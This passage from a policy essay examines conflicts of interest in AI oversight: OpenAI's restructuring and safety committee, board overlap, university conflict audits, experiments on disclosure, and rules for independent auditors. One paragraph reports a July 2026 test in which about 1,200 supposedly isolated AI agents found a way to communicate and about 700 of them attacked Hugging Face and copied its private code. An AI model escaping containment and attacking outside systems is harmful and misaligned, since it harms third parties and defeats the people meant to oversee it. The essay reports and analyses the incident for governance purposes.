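**Safety decisions.** On safety and security issues, the company's directors, unlike those of an ordinary PBC, may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee with a contractual right to approve the company's actions on these issues. The committee can stop a model's release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the company but can attend its board meetings and see what its directors see.

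These provisions are unusually strong, but they apply only to decisions that someone classifies as safety or security decisions, and OpenAI has not publicly explained how it makes that classification. If the company cuts a model's testing time from six weeks to two in order to beat a competitor, its executives might call this a scheduling decision.

**Dependence on Microsoft.** OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft used to exclude AGI, and the nonprofit's board decided when OpenAI had achieved it. The board could therefore end Microsoft's claim on the most important technology. Under the October 2025 terms, an independent panel must verify any declaration of AGI. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services,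 although Microsoft gave up its exclusive position as a supplier. OpenAI now has more investors and suppliers than in 2023, so it depends less on Microsoft, but its nonprofit board has lost one of its strongest powers.

### What has happened to the safeguards since

Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer at Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, wrote the 2026 update with four other critics of the restructuring. They graded OpenAI's compliance with each undertaking and found, based on public information, that it had met or presumably met most of them.

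| Undertaking | What was known in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| The Foundation keeps control through Class N shares | It still held them |
| The safety committee can halt releases | It had formally requested two delays |
| The company gives the Foundation staff and technology free of charge | No sign of staff dedicated to overseeing the company |
| A second Foundation director stays off the company's board within a year | Paul Christiano joined in September 2026 |
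| The company publishes a yearly report on its mission | The first was due around the end of October |
| Most company directors are independent | The company's own board decides who counts |

The two delays Kolter described under oath in May 2026 are the best evidence that the committee has some real power. He added that the committee had caused other delays by asking for more information, and that nobody had resisted. He did not explain in that testimony what the committee was worried about, so the delays could have lasted days over missing paperwork or months over a serious danger.

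The two delayed releases do weaken an earlier criticism. When the restructuring closed, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. The board had tried to in 2023 and failed. Delaying the two releases was a more modest use of power, but it seems to have worked.

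The committee faced a harder case in July 2026. While OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of unreleased models, about 1,200 AI agents meant to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate. Around 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and copied some of its private code. OpenAI did not realise for a week that its models were responsible. Its staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". After agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company fixed the server and resumed testing three days later.

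The committee's power to halt a release did not help, because the models did the damage before their release. Its authority also covers the development of models, so it could have demanded stricter isolation or a pause. Whitmer and his co-authors could not determine whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings. They consider OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the rule that only the mission may count in safety decisions. The incident shows that OpenAI made serious mistakes, but companies can make such mistakes without thinking about profit. To show a breach, someone would need records of why the staff let the tests continue. California's attorney general has since opened an investigation, according to the *Report Card*, and can presumably request those records.

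To notice a problem like this, a committee of part-time directors needs people inside the company who report to it. The Foundation has a formal right to demand them. The company must supply reasonable services and staff without charge, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable. Yet by September 2026 the Foundation had announced no staff for this work and had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part that "ensures safety". That description leaves out the Foundation's most important duty under the agreements. The committee will, however, receive at least one report from the outside assessors now working inside OpenAI, which should give it some information the company did not select.

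### One board in two rooms

The Foundation may have asked for so little because nine of its 11 directors also sit on the company's board. If they wanted engineers to check the company's safety work, they would have to ask themselves, as company directors, to give up engineers.

In July 2026 OpenAI added two more joint directors, David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY. They brought Wall Street experience ahead of a possible listing, according to *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026). Both banks are OpenAI customers. Whitmer and his co-authors count six directors with commercial ties: Vélez; Vince; Altman; Taylor, whose company Sierra builds chatbots with OpenAI's models; D'Angelo, whose company Quora is a large customer; and Adebayo Ogunlesi, whose investment firm helps to finance AI data centres.

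A customer is less conflicted than a shareholder and may want safe products, but a bank that relies on OpenAI's newest model would not welcome a three-month delay. If all six directors withdrew from a vote, only five of the Foundation's 11 would remain, and three of those five also sit on the company's board. The company also helps supervise the people who are supposed to supervise it. Its board decides whether business ties compromise a director's independence, and its compliance chief helps train the directors who sit on both boards in their duties to the charity.

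Paul Christiano's appointment to OpenAI's board on 9 September improved matters. He also joined the safety committee. He is an AI safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI, and he was one of the three independent directors who approved Ought's sale of Elicit. A company that wanted only a sympathetic director would not have chosen him. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, reports that Christiano sees a significant near-term risk of losing control of AI and does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on course to reduce it to an acceptable level.

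His appointment meets Delaware's condition, which requires two Foundation directors who are not on the company's board. California's version requires "at least one current NFP director" besides Kolter to serve only on the nonprofit's board. On a strict reading, someone who was already a director in October 2025 should have left the company's board. The otherwise severe *Report Card* accepts that Christiano's appointment satisfied the agreement, though "just barely". Either way, two directors can ask difficult questions but can't outvote nine.

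### Whether the nonprofit got a fair deal

Rose Chan Loui, who directs a centre on nonprofit law at the University of California, Los Angeles, argued during the negotiations that the nonprofit needed to be paid for its control of OpenAI as well as for its share of the profits. Control of a company that might build AGI could be worth far more than a normal minority stake, and perhaps no amount of money could replace it. Her argument was strongest against the December 2024 plan, under which the nonprofit would have sold that control. It applies less directly to the final deal, because the Foundation kept the right to appoint directors.

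The nonprofit clearly gave up its claim to all profits above the caps. Suppose the caps would have limited investors and employees to a total of $1 trillion. If OpenAI eventually paid out $800 billion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the old terms, but a 26 percent stake would bring it $208 billion. If OpenAI paid out $5 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $4 trillion under the old terms, compared with $1.3 trillion from the stake. The old terms are better for the nonprofit once payouts exceed about $1.35 trillion. This comparison leaves out the warrant, which would reduce the nonprofit's loss above that point, and dilution, which would increase it.

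OpenAI's founders created the caps for the extreme case in which one company captures much of the world's wealth, and the charity loses most of its protection in that case under the new terms. A charity that needed money soon would sensibly prefer the new terms. Whitmer and his co-authors acknowledge the benefit of having money to spend earlier, but they still call the restructuring "a major loss for the public".

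The price is also difficult for outsiders to check. Jennings had her own adviser, but her announcement contains no valuation. California's agreement relies on information from OpenAI, including its assurance that the deal was financially fair to the nonprofit. The attorneys general were independent and had a year to examine the numbers, which is far better protection than Apollo's or Ought's donors had.

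Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University's Fletcher School, is more worried about OpenAI's purpose than about price. He points out that OpenAI's tax filings once described its mission as building AI that "safely" benefits humanity, but no longer include that word. The change looks bad, but the tax form doesn't bind OpenAI. The agreements preserve the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, and Jennings describes that mission as including the safe development of AGI. How the safety committee uses its powers will matter much more than the wording of the tax form.

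Whitmer's view seems the most accurate. He and his co-authors consider the mission-only rule for safety decisions the attorneys general's most important achievement, but they still find the new safeguards "notably weaker" than the original ones. The final terms are a large improvement on the December 2024 plan, which would have ended nonprofit control.

OpenAI's claim that it had to end nonprofit control to raise money also looks doubtful, because five months after the restructuring, investors supplied $122 billion to a company whose directors they could not appoint. They evidently cared more about removing the profit caps than about control. They may also have concluded from the events of 2023 that the nonprofit would seldom use its power, in which case the fundraising is less reassuring about the safeguards.

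### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had betrayed the charitable purpose he had donated to support. By then he owned a competing AI company, which gave him a reason to obstruct OpenAI whether or not his claims were right. OpenAI replied that Musk had supported creating a for-profit company in 2017 and had wanted to control it.

The trial in Oakland, California, ended on 18 May 2026. A nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late, Michigan Public (2026) reported, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed. According to Fortune (2026), the jury decided only that Musk had missed a three-year deadline, not whether OpenAI had violated its nonprofit purpose. It also rejected as too late his claim that Microsoft had helped with the violation.

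After the verdict, OpenAI's lawyer said the facts showed that OpenAI was "a not-for-profit, mission-driven organization", the Daily Journal reported. The verdict does not establish that, because the jurors answered only questions about timing. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal, according to The Decoder (2026). Two of his companies also have an antitrust case against OpenAI, but it does not concern the charity. It goes to a Texas jury in March 2027, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026).

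The deadline is an obstacle for donors because a nonprofit can change gradually, as OpenAI did by creating a subsidiary, then accepting one large investor, then removing the caps. A donor who objects to the first step may look unreasonable, but may miss the deadline by waiting for the last. The trial did make useful evidence public, however, including Kolter's account of the delayed releases and much of what is known about Altman's other investments.

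### A charity with nearly all its wealth in one company

The Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million and ended it with $167 billion, more than any other US charity, according to a New York Times report on its tax filing, cited in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Of this, $140.2 billion was equity in OpenAI and $26.8 billion was the right to more OpenAI shares. Nearly all of the Foundation's wealth therefore depends on the company it oversees.

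The Foundation has given away very little of this so far. It made about $41 million in grants to more than 200 organisations in 2025. It has since approved $1 billion in commitments over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). The $1 billion is only 0.6 percent of its assets. US private foundations must generally spend about 5 percent a year, which would be more than $8 billion here, but the Foundation is exempt because it is legally a public charity. Its new staff need time to find good projects, and it can't easily turn private shares into cash. Still, if its leaders are right that AGI is close, money it saves for the 2040s may arrive too late to help.

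One of the OpenAI Foundation's programmes, AI resilience, supports what the Foundation describes as technical solutions for minimising AI's risks. A serious programme of this kind would eventually fund research that embarrasses OpenAI. If the Foundation gave a university $5 million to test ChatGPT, and the results lowered OpenAI's value by 1 percent, the Foundation's equity would fall by about $1.4 billion, or 280 times the grant.

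That comparison exaggerates the temptation. An institute with a $10 million budget might have to dismiss people if its shares fell by a tenth. The same fall in the Foundation's equity would lose it $14 billion but leave enough to give away $1 billion a year for more than a century. The Foundation could therefore withstand a loss caused by its honesty, and its legal duty is to the mission, not to the share price.

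The greater difficulty is that the people who make the Foundation's decisions have ties to the company. Wojciech Zaremba, who leads the AI resilience programme, co-founded OpenAI, and most of the directors above him also direct the company. Researchers who want a grant may avoid proposing a study of OpenAI even if nobody discourages them, and those who accept a grant may lose credibility with outsiders. METR refuses donations made at the direction of AI companies' employees, and this policy might well rule out the Foundation's money as long as Altman helps direct the Foundation.

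The Foundation could fund critics credibly if it let someone else choose them. It might transfer $500 million, about 0.3 percent of its wealth, to an independent charity with its own board, no OpenAI shares and no obligation to report its choices in advance. The payment should be irrevocable and large enough to last ten years, so that the charity does not need to please the Foundation to get more money.

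The Foundation should also begin to sell its shares. OpenAI's finance chief told employees in August 2026 that it would be a public company in 2027 or sooner, and a listing would make selling much easier. Because the safety committee may learn of a dangerous flaw before investors do, the Foundation would need an outside manager and a fixed schedule for its sales, just as a small institute would. Whitmer and his co-authors also want OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's Class N powers and the committee's contractual rights will survive a listing.

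### What a small institute can copy

The separation of control from ownership is the best part of the 2025 terms, and it does not depend on OpenAI's size. A small institute can do something similar with a veto share, but it must negotiate for one at the start, because no attorney general will negotiate one on its behalf later.

The institute should also make sure it could survive a confrontation with the company. OpenAI's directors had legal authority in 2023 but almost no staff. If 25 of an institute's 30 employees move to its company and receive shares, the institute's board will be in the same position. To avoid this, the institute could keep a few engineers, a copy of the software with the right to use it, and enough cash for a year. For a small team, these might cost $1 million or $2 million, which is a reason to decide early whether control is worth having.

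Board overlap is much easier to avoid in a small organisation. A five-person board needs only three members with no role in the company. OpenAI can easily afford to recruit such people, so it has nine joint directors by choice.

Other parts of the case would mislead a small institute. OpenAI did need large amounts of capital, but a company that sells monitoring software can often grow on a few million dollars and its revenue. Its founders can't use OpenAI's argument for raising capital without showing their own figures. OpenAI could also keep an unusual structure because investors were so eager to buy its shares. A start-up with one interested investor may have to accept more of that investor's terms.

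Most small conversions will also not get the scrutiny that OpenAI's did. Two attorneys general spent a year reviewing it, one with advice from an investment bank, and hundreds of journalists covered it. An institute can partly make up for this by giving its largest donors 60 days' notice of any sale or conversion, along with the valuation and the names of the directors who will vote. Donors can then object while the institute can still change the plan.

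## Checking that the rules are kept and acting when they are broken

Rules on shares, testing and recusal have to work for years after a sale or conversion, when few outsiders are paying attention. Universities have the longest experience with such rules. Audits show that many never adopted a policy on their own conflicts of interest, and that others adopted one but found almost no conflicts.

### What audits of universities found

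In 2006 Susan Ehringhaus of the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) and her colleagues surveyed the deans of all 125 US medical schools that train MDs. Four years earlier, an AAMC task force had recommended that schools adopt policies covering their own financial interests. Only 30 of 79 schools had done so, Inside Higher Ed reported. Another 29 were working on a policy, and the other 20 were not or did not know. More schools, about 70 percent, had rules covering their senior officials' financial interests.

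In 2011, the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), who audits the department's agencies, surveyed a random sample of 250 institutions with National Institutes of Health grants. According to Policy & Medicine's *HHS OIG* (2011), 156 replied. Of these, 69 had written policies on institutional conflicts, and 40 of the 69 had a committee to review such conflicts. Only 18 institutions had identified any conflicts, 38 in all. The most common type was equity in a private company, and institutions most often responded by disclosing the conflict.

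Thirty-eight looks low, given the earlier estimate that two thirds of academic institutions held equity in start-ups that sponsored research there. The two samples differ, but institutions with a policy were also far more likely to find conflicts (15 of 69) than those without one (3 of 87). Institutions with more commercial ties may be more likely to write a policy, which could explain part of the gap, but the rest is probably because some institutions never looked for conflicts.

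The HHS Office of Inspector General recommended that the NIH regulate institutional conflicts of interest at its grantees. The office's *Institutional Conflicts of Interest at NIH Grantees* lists the recommendation as closed in April 2024 without being implemented.

Checks on individual researchers have also been weak. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Report focuses on researchers' conflicts of interest*, a 2009 report by the same office found that 90 percent of NIH grantees let researchers decide which interests to report, and that grantees did not routinely verify the answers. The National Science Foundation (NSF) Office of Inspector General's *Audit of NSF's Oversight of Grantee Institutions' Conflicts of Interest* (2011) found that the agency received no conflict reports from its grantees between April 2007 and March 2010.

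Oversight at the NIH later improved. In the 2018 fiscal year, institutions reported 2,755 researchers' conflicts, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *NIH Has Made Strides in Reviewing Financial Conflicts of Interest* (2019). But the NIH had no procedure for checking whether its staff reviewed these reports consistently. A companion audit, *The National Institutes of Health Has Limited Policies, Procedures, and Controls*, found that 1,013 of 1,875 grantees had not posted the conflict policy the rules required. Auditors contacted 90 of these grantees, all with websites. Of those, 41 either had no policy or did not answer, and some did not know they needed one.

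The NIH replied that the 1,013 institutions received less than 5 percent of its research funding. That is reassuring about the NIH's money, but small institutions were evidently the most likely to lack a policy, and an AI safety institute would be small.

Conflict of interest policies have not clearly improved over time. *Changes in U.S. medical school conflict of interest policies* (Bhat, Shenoy and colleagues, 2026) graded 30 leading schools on their rules about industry ties in teaching. Between 2014 and 2023, scores fell at 14 schools and rose at 11, and the average barely changed. *Institutional conflicts of interest in health-related research*, a 2026 review, concludes that most institutions still lack a policy on institutional conflicts. It is also unclear how much these policies achieve. None of the 22 studies in the systematic review *Conflict of Interest Policies at Medical Schools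 and Teaching Hospitals* measured whether a policy changed the research.

An institute could find out whether its staff follow its policy by having an outsider pick ten studies at random each year and check whether anyone compared them with the institute's list of shareholdings before work began. If staff skipped this step for a fifth of all studies, a sample of ten would include at least one omission 89 percent of the time.

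### Why disclosure alone is weak

Nearly every policy on conflicts of interest relies on disclosure, as Loewenstein, Cain and Sah point out in *The Limits of Transparency*. Disclosure takes little effort, and nobody has to give anything up. But it protects readers only if they know how far to discount what they read and the conflicted person does not exaggerate more in response. Experiments cast doubt on both assumptions.

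Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore ran the best-known experiment, which Cain's dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes in detail. They recruited 147 students and asked some of them, the estimators, to guess the value of the coins in six jars. The estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away. The other students, the advisers, examined each jar closely and suggested a value. Estimators always earned more for accurate guesses. One group of advisers also earned more when the estimator guessed accurately, while two other groups earned more when the estimator guessed too high. In one of those two groups, the estimator received a note in large bold type explaining how the adviser was paid.

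| Average (the jars held $18.16) | Adviser paid for accuracy | Conflict hidden | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure raised the advice by $4 but widened the gap between the advice and the estimators' guesses by only about $2.50. Estimators made larger errors and earned about a fifth less, although the difference in pay narrowly missed statistical significance. Most people underestimated the jars' value, so the inflated advice happened to bring the average guess very close to the true value, even though individual guesses were further off.

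*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examines two reasons why advisers may give more biased advice after disclosing a conflict of interest. They may exaggerate because they expect the other person to discount their advice, and they may feel less obliged to hold back once that person has been warned.

A second experiment used a more familiar task, pairing 261 people for four rounds of estimating the sale prices of local houses. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers with a hidden conflict suggested $236,137 on average, and those who had to write out a disclosure by hand suggested $255,394. Recipients discounted the advice more after a disclosure, but the advice was also about $19,000 further from the actual prices.

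Disclosure can improve advice when advisers are able to refuse the conflict of interest. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) asked advisers to help others guess the number of filled dots in a grid. When advisers could not avoid the conflict, disclosure more than tripled their average exaggeration, from 29 dots to 92. In the next experiment, advisers could avoid the conflict by choosing to be paid for accuracy. The share who accepted the conflict fell from 63 percent without disclosure to 33 percent when advisers knew they would have to disclose it, and recipients got more accurate advice.

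Later experiments by other researchers found that disclosure reduced bias when advisers could build a reputation, when recipients could punish bad advice, or when advisers worked under strong professional norms. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, object that advisers in those experiments often had to lie outright to mislead anyone. A biased doctor can usually believe, or at least plausibly claim, that the advice was sound. Cain is defending his own earlier work, but the objection is a good one, and it also applies to AI evaluators, who can honestly defend most choices of tasks or pass marks.

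Evidence on disclosure from outside the laboratory is mixed. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* cites studies finding that a Massachusetts law on disclosing drug companies' payments to doctors reduced prescriptions of several kinds of drug. A later federal law hardly changed average payments, but companies paid fewer doctors and paid those doctors more.

Disclosure seems most useful before a conflict exists. If directors know that the size and value of any stake will appear on the first page of every related report, they may decline the shares. Once a conflict exists, disclosure works better when readers can detect biased choices. An institute that publishes its test plan in advance and gives an outsider the log of every run has fewer ways to explain away a result that suits its interests.

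### Signs an outsider can check

Donors, journalists and other researchers can look for signs that an institute's rules are failing, even though they cannot read its emails. Each sign may have an innocent explanation, so it is a reason to ask questions and not proof of a breach.

| Sign | Where to look | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Deals with insiders or their companies | Annual tax return | A fair price approved by independent directors |
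| One client supplies a large share of revenue | Accounts, or a direct question | A young organisation with few clients |
| Findings on the affiliate appear late or never | Announced or registered studies compared with published ones | The developer asked for time to fix a flaw |
| Several staff move to the affiliate | Staff pages and professional profiles | The institute ran out of money for their project |
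| Research on one subject stops | List of publications before and after the deal | The lead researcher left |
| No recorded recusals | Minutes, or a yearly count from the board | No relevant decision came up |

US charities must make their annual tax return, Form 990, available to the public. On it, they state whether they have a conflict-of-interest policy and regularly monitor compliance. Schedule L lists certain transactions with insiders and companies they largely own, and Schedule R lists organisations under common control. A company in which the charity owns 10 percent will not normally appear on Schedule R, so a company's absence is little evidence that the charity has no stake in it. The return also arrives late. A charity whose financial year ends in December can file its 2026 return as late as November 2027, 22 months after a sale in January 2026.

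A change in research agenda is harder to hide but also harder to interpret. Suppose that in the two years before an institute acquired shares in a monitoring company, eight of its 24 reports described ways to defeat monitors, and in the two years after, only one of 24 did. If each report still had a one-in-three chance of being on that subject, a drop this large would occur less than once in a thousand times. It is therefore unlikely to be chance, and the institute should be able to explain it.

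The number of times directors recused themselves is the easiest figure to request and one of the most useful. If two of five directors own shares in the affiliate, and the board has renewed the affiliate's licence and approved a joint project during the year, the number should not be zero. A board that doesn't keep count probably doesn't enforce its recusal rule.

### Who can act from outside

State attorneys general have the broadest powers over US charities. They can demand records, sue directors and recover assets. They can also negotiate terms, as two of them did with OpenAI. But they mostly protect a charity's money and purpose, and few have the staff to decide whether a test of an AI monitor was too easy. The IRS can tax an insider who underpaid for a charity's software, but a biased study breaks no tax rule.

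Funders can enforce conflict-of-interest rules through their grants. If an institution fails to manage a researcher's conflict, the NIH can refuse to cover costs, withhold new grants, or suspend or end the existing one. A private donor usually has only the rights in its grant agreement, so it should secure the rights it needs before paying. For example, the agreement could require the institute to report a breach within ten days and pay for an outside review, and let the donor hold back the last $500,000 of a $2 million grant until the institute complies. The penalty should be much smaller for an institute that reports its own breach, because staff have a strong reason to hide problems if the donor always cancels the grant.

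Journals can publish a correction, retract a paper or refuse future submissions from its authors. These penalties matter less in AI safety, where evaluators publish many important reports on their own websites. No editor can order a correction there, so the institute needs an outside panel with the contractual right to attach a notice to any report.

Sponsors that supply money, models or data can act fastest when an evaluator breaks the rules, because they can end its access the same day. But a sponsor that is an AI developer has an interest in the findings and could use a minor breach as an excuse to remove a critic. The evaluator's contract should therefore let the developer suspend access over a conflict of interest only if an independent person agrees that the breach is serious.

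For most small institutes, donors are the best outside enforcers, because they can act within weeks and do not need to prove a crime. Donors who own shares in the companies concerned should let someone else decide whether to act.

### The rules for financial auditors

Auditors of public companies work under stricter rules than any AI evaluator. They check a company's accounts on behalf of investors, but the company pays them. By 2000, many accounting firms were earning more from consulting than from auditing, and often sold both to the same client. Enron collapsed in 2001 after its auditor, Arthur Andersen, failed to correct or expose profits overstated by hundreds of millions of dollars.

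Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The Act bars audit firms from selling their audit clients services such as bookkeeping, valuation or the design of financial systems. The partner who leads an audit must hand it over after five years. If someone who worked on a company's audit becomes its chief executive or chief financial officer, the firm generally cannot audit that company for a year. The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms and can bar them from auditing public companies.

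Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose similar rules for AI. Auditors would have no direct financial stake in the companies they assess and would keep consulting separate from auditing. People moving between auditors and developers in either direction would have to wait. Some of these limits are hard to meet in a field with few developers and few experts:

- **Limits on revenue from one client.** Other professions often treat 10 or 15 percent of a firm's annual fees as the point at which a client threatens its independence. An evaluator that earned all its money equally from four developers would get 25 percent from each. It would need at least seven equal clients to stay below 15 percent, and there may not be seven developers of the most advanced models.
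- **Rotation.** Replacing the person who leads an evaluation costs little beyond some lost experience. Replacing the whole organisation is much harder. OpenAI already has four outside assessors, so replacing them all just once would take four more qualified organisations.
- **Shares and recent jobs.** Many of the best candidates worked at a developer and own shares they cannot quickly sell. If 40 of 100 qualified people have such ties, a complete ban removes two fifths of the field.

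Brundage and colleagues would therefore allow some exceptions. The lead auditor could hold no direct equity in the company under audit, but other team members could hold some if they disclosed it. A recent employee of the company could do a narrow technical task but not lead the audit. The lead auditor might also have to sign the findings personally, a requirement that has improved results in financial auditing and costs almost nothing.

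AI evaluators could adopt the ban on other sales, the limits on lead auditors and the personal signature now. The ban would cost some evaluators money but would not reduce the number of qualified people. A strict revenue limit or compulsory rotation of organisations could leave some developers with no evaluator, so those rules can wait until the field is larger.

### Proposals to change who chooses and pays

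Under Sarbanes-Oxley, a company still chooses and pays its auditor. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress by the end of 2026 on other ways to pay AI auditors. The colleagues include staff of Apollo, METR, Transluce and UL Solutions. These organizations could all gain from more demand for audits, though the stricter rules would also apply to them.

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that developers pay into a common fund run by an independent nonprofit. Each would contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million for the largest companies at the time. The fund would choose and pay the assessors and rotate them after a set period, so a developer could no longer punish a harsh report by cancelling a contract.

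An assessor might instead depend on the fund for nearly all its income. This is safer only if developers cannot control the fund, but Koivula and Tlaie would let the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, set it up and provide the first money. Developers could also threaten to stop contributing. Committing them to pay for five years, whatever the assessors find, would make this threat much weaker.

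The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors, collect fees from developers and assign an auditor to each job. Assigning auditors would stop developers from choosing lenient ones. But the fee system would be optional, and developers with problems to hide would have less reason to join than others. Governments could encourage them to join by buying AI systems only from companies that take part.

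Accreditation also depends on what the accrediting body measures. Under the EU's AI Act, outside evaluators help assess the most serious risks from the most capable general-purpose models. In July 2026, the European AI Office met experts from 19 organisations to discuss a system for scoring these evaluators. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* says evaluators should have relevant expertise and be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. The office may still change its approach. It should set a minimum score for independence so that a team's expertise can't make up for its dependence on one developer.

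The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) covers US state and federal bills, executive actions and industry plans. Some would have private organisations certify models, while others would create a single testing body or require government approval before release. The centre's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public. It gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow to change how employers behaved. A law that requires an independent evaluator but lets the developer choose both the evaluator and the questions would leave much of the conflict of interest in place.

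### What to do after a breach

Suppose an institute reports that a company's monitor caught 85 of 100 recorded attacks. Four months later, it learns that the engineer who chose the recordings held stock options in the company and had told nobody. By then, a developer has already used the report to let its coding agents work without human checks.

The institute should first freeze every decision that depends on the report. On the same day, it should take the engineer off related work, preserve the test logs and emails, and ask the developer to restore its human checks. If the institute itself owns shares in the company, it must not sell any yet.

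Within a few days, the institute should disclose the breach to its outside panel, its donors and everyone it knows has relied on the report, and put a notice on the report. The notice only needs to explain that the engineer had an undisclosed interest and that outsiders are checking the work. If the institute waited for a full investigation, the developer's customers would bear the risk in the meantime, though waiting would spare the institute some embarrassment if the result was right.

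Outsiders should then redo the analysis. Under the NIH's rules, an institution has 120 days after it confirms a breach to review whether the research was biased. If it finds bias, it must report the effect and its plan for addressing it, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General. This is a useful precedent, but the institution reviews itself, and four months is a long time in AI, where the developer may have replaced the model by then. Two outside evaluators who each cost $250,000 a year could do three weeks' work for about $29,000. They should choose new recordings as well as rerun the old ones, because the engineer could have influenced the result most by choosing which recordings to use. They should also check the engineer's other work from the same period.

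The institute must correct the record whatever the second test shows. If the monitor catches 83 of 100 new attacks, the original result stands, because chance alone can easily move such a score by several points. The report should still carry a permanent note about the options and the second test. If the monitor catches only 60, the institute should withdraw the report and contact the developer directly, because people who have already acted on a report rarely go back to read its corrections.

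The institute should wait until then to deal with the financial interest that caused the breach. The engineer should give up either the options or all evaluation work in that market, and deliberate concealment may justify dismissal. The institute should also find out why nobody knew about the options. If its annual form covered shares but not options, the institute should add options and have everyone fill in the form again. If the breach arose from the institute's own shares, it should hand them to an outside manager once the corrected report is public, and stop testing the company's products until the manager has sold the shares.
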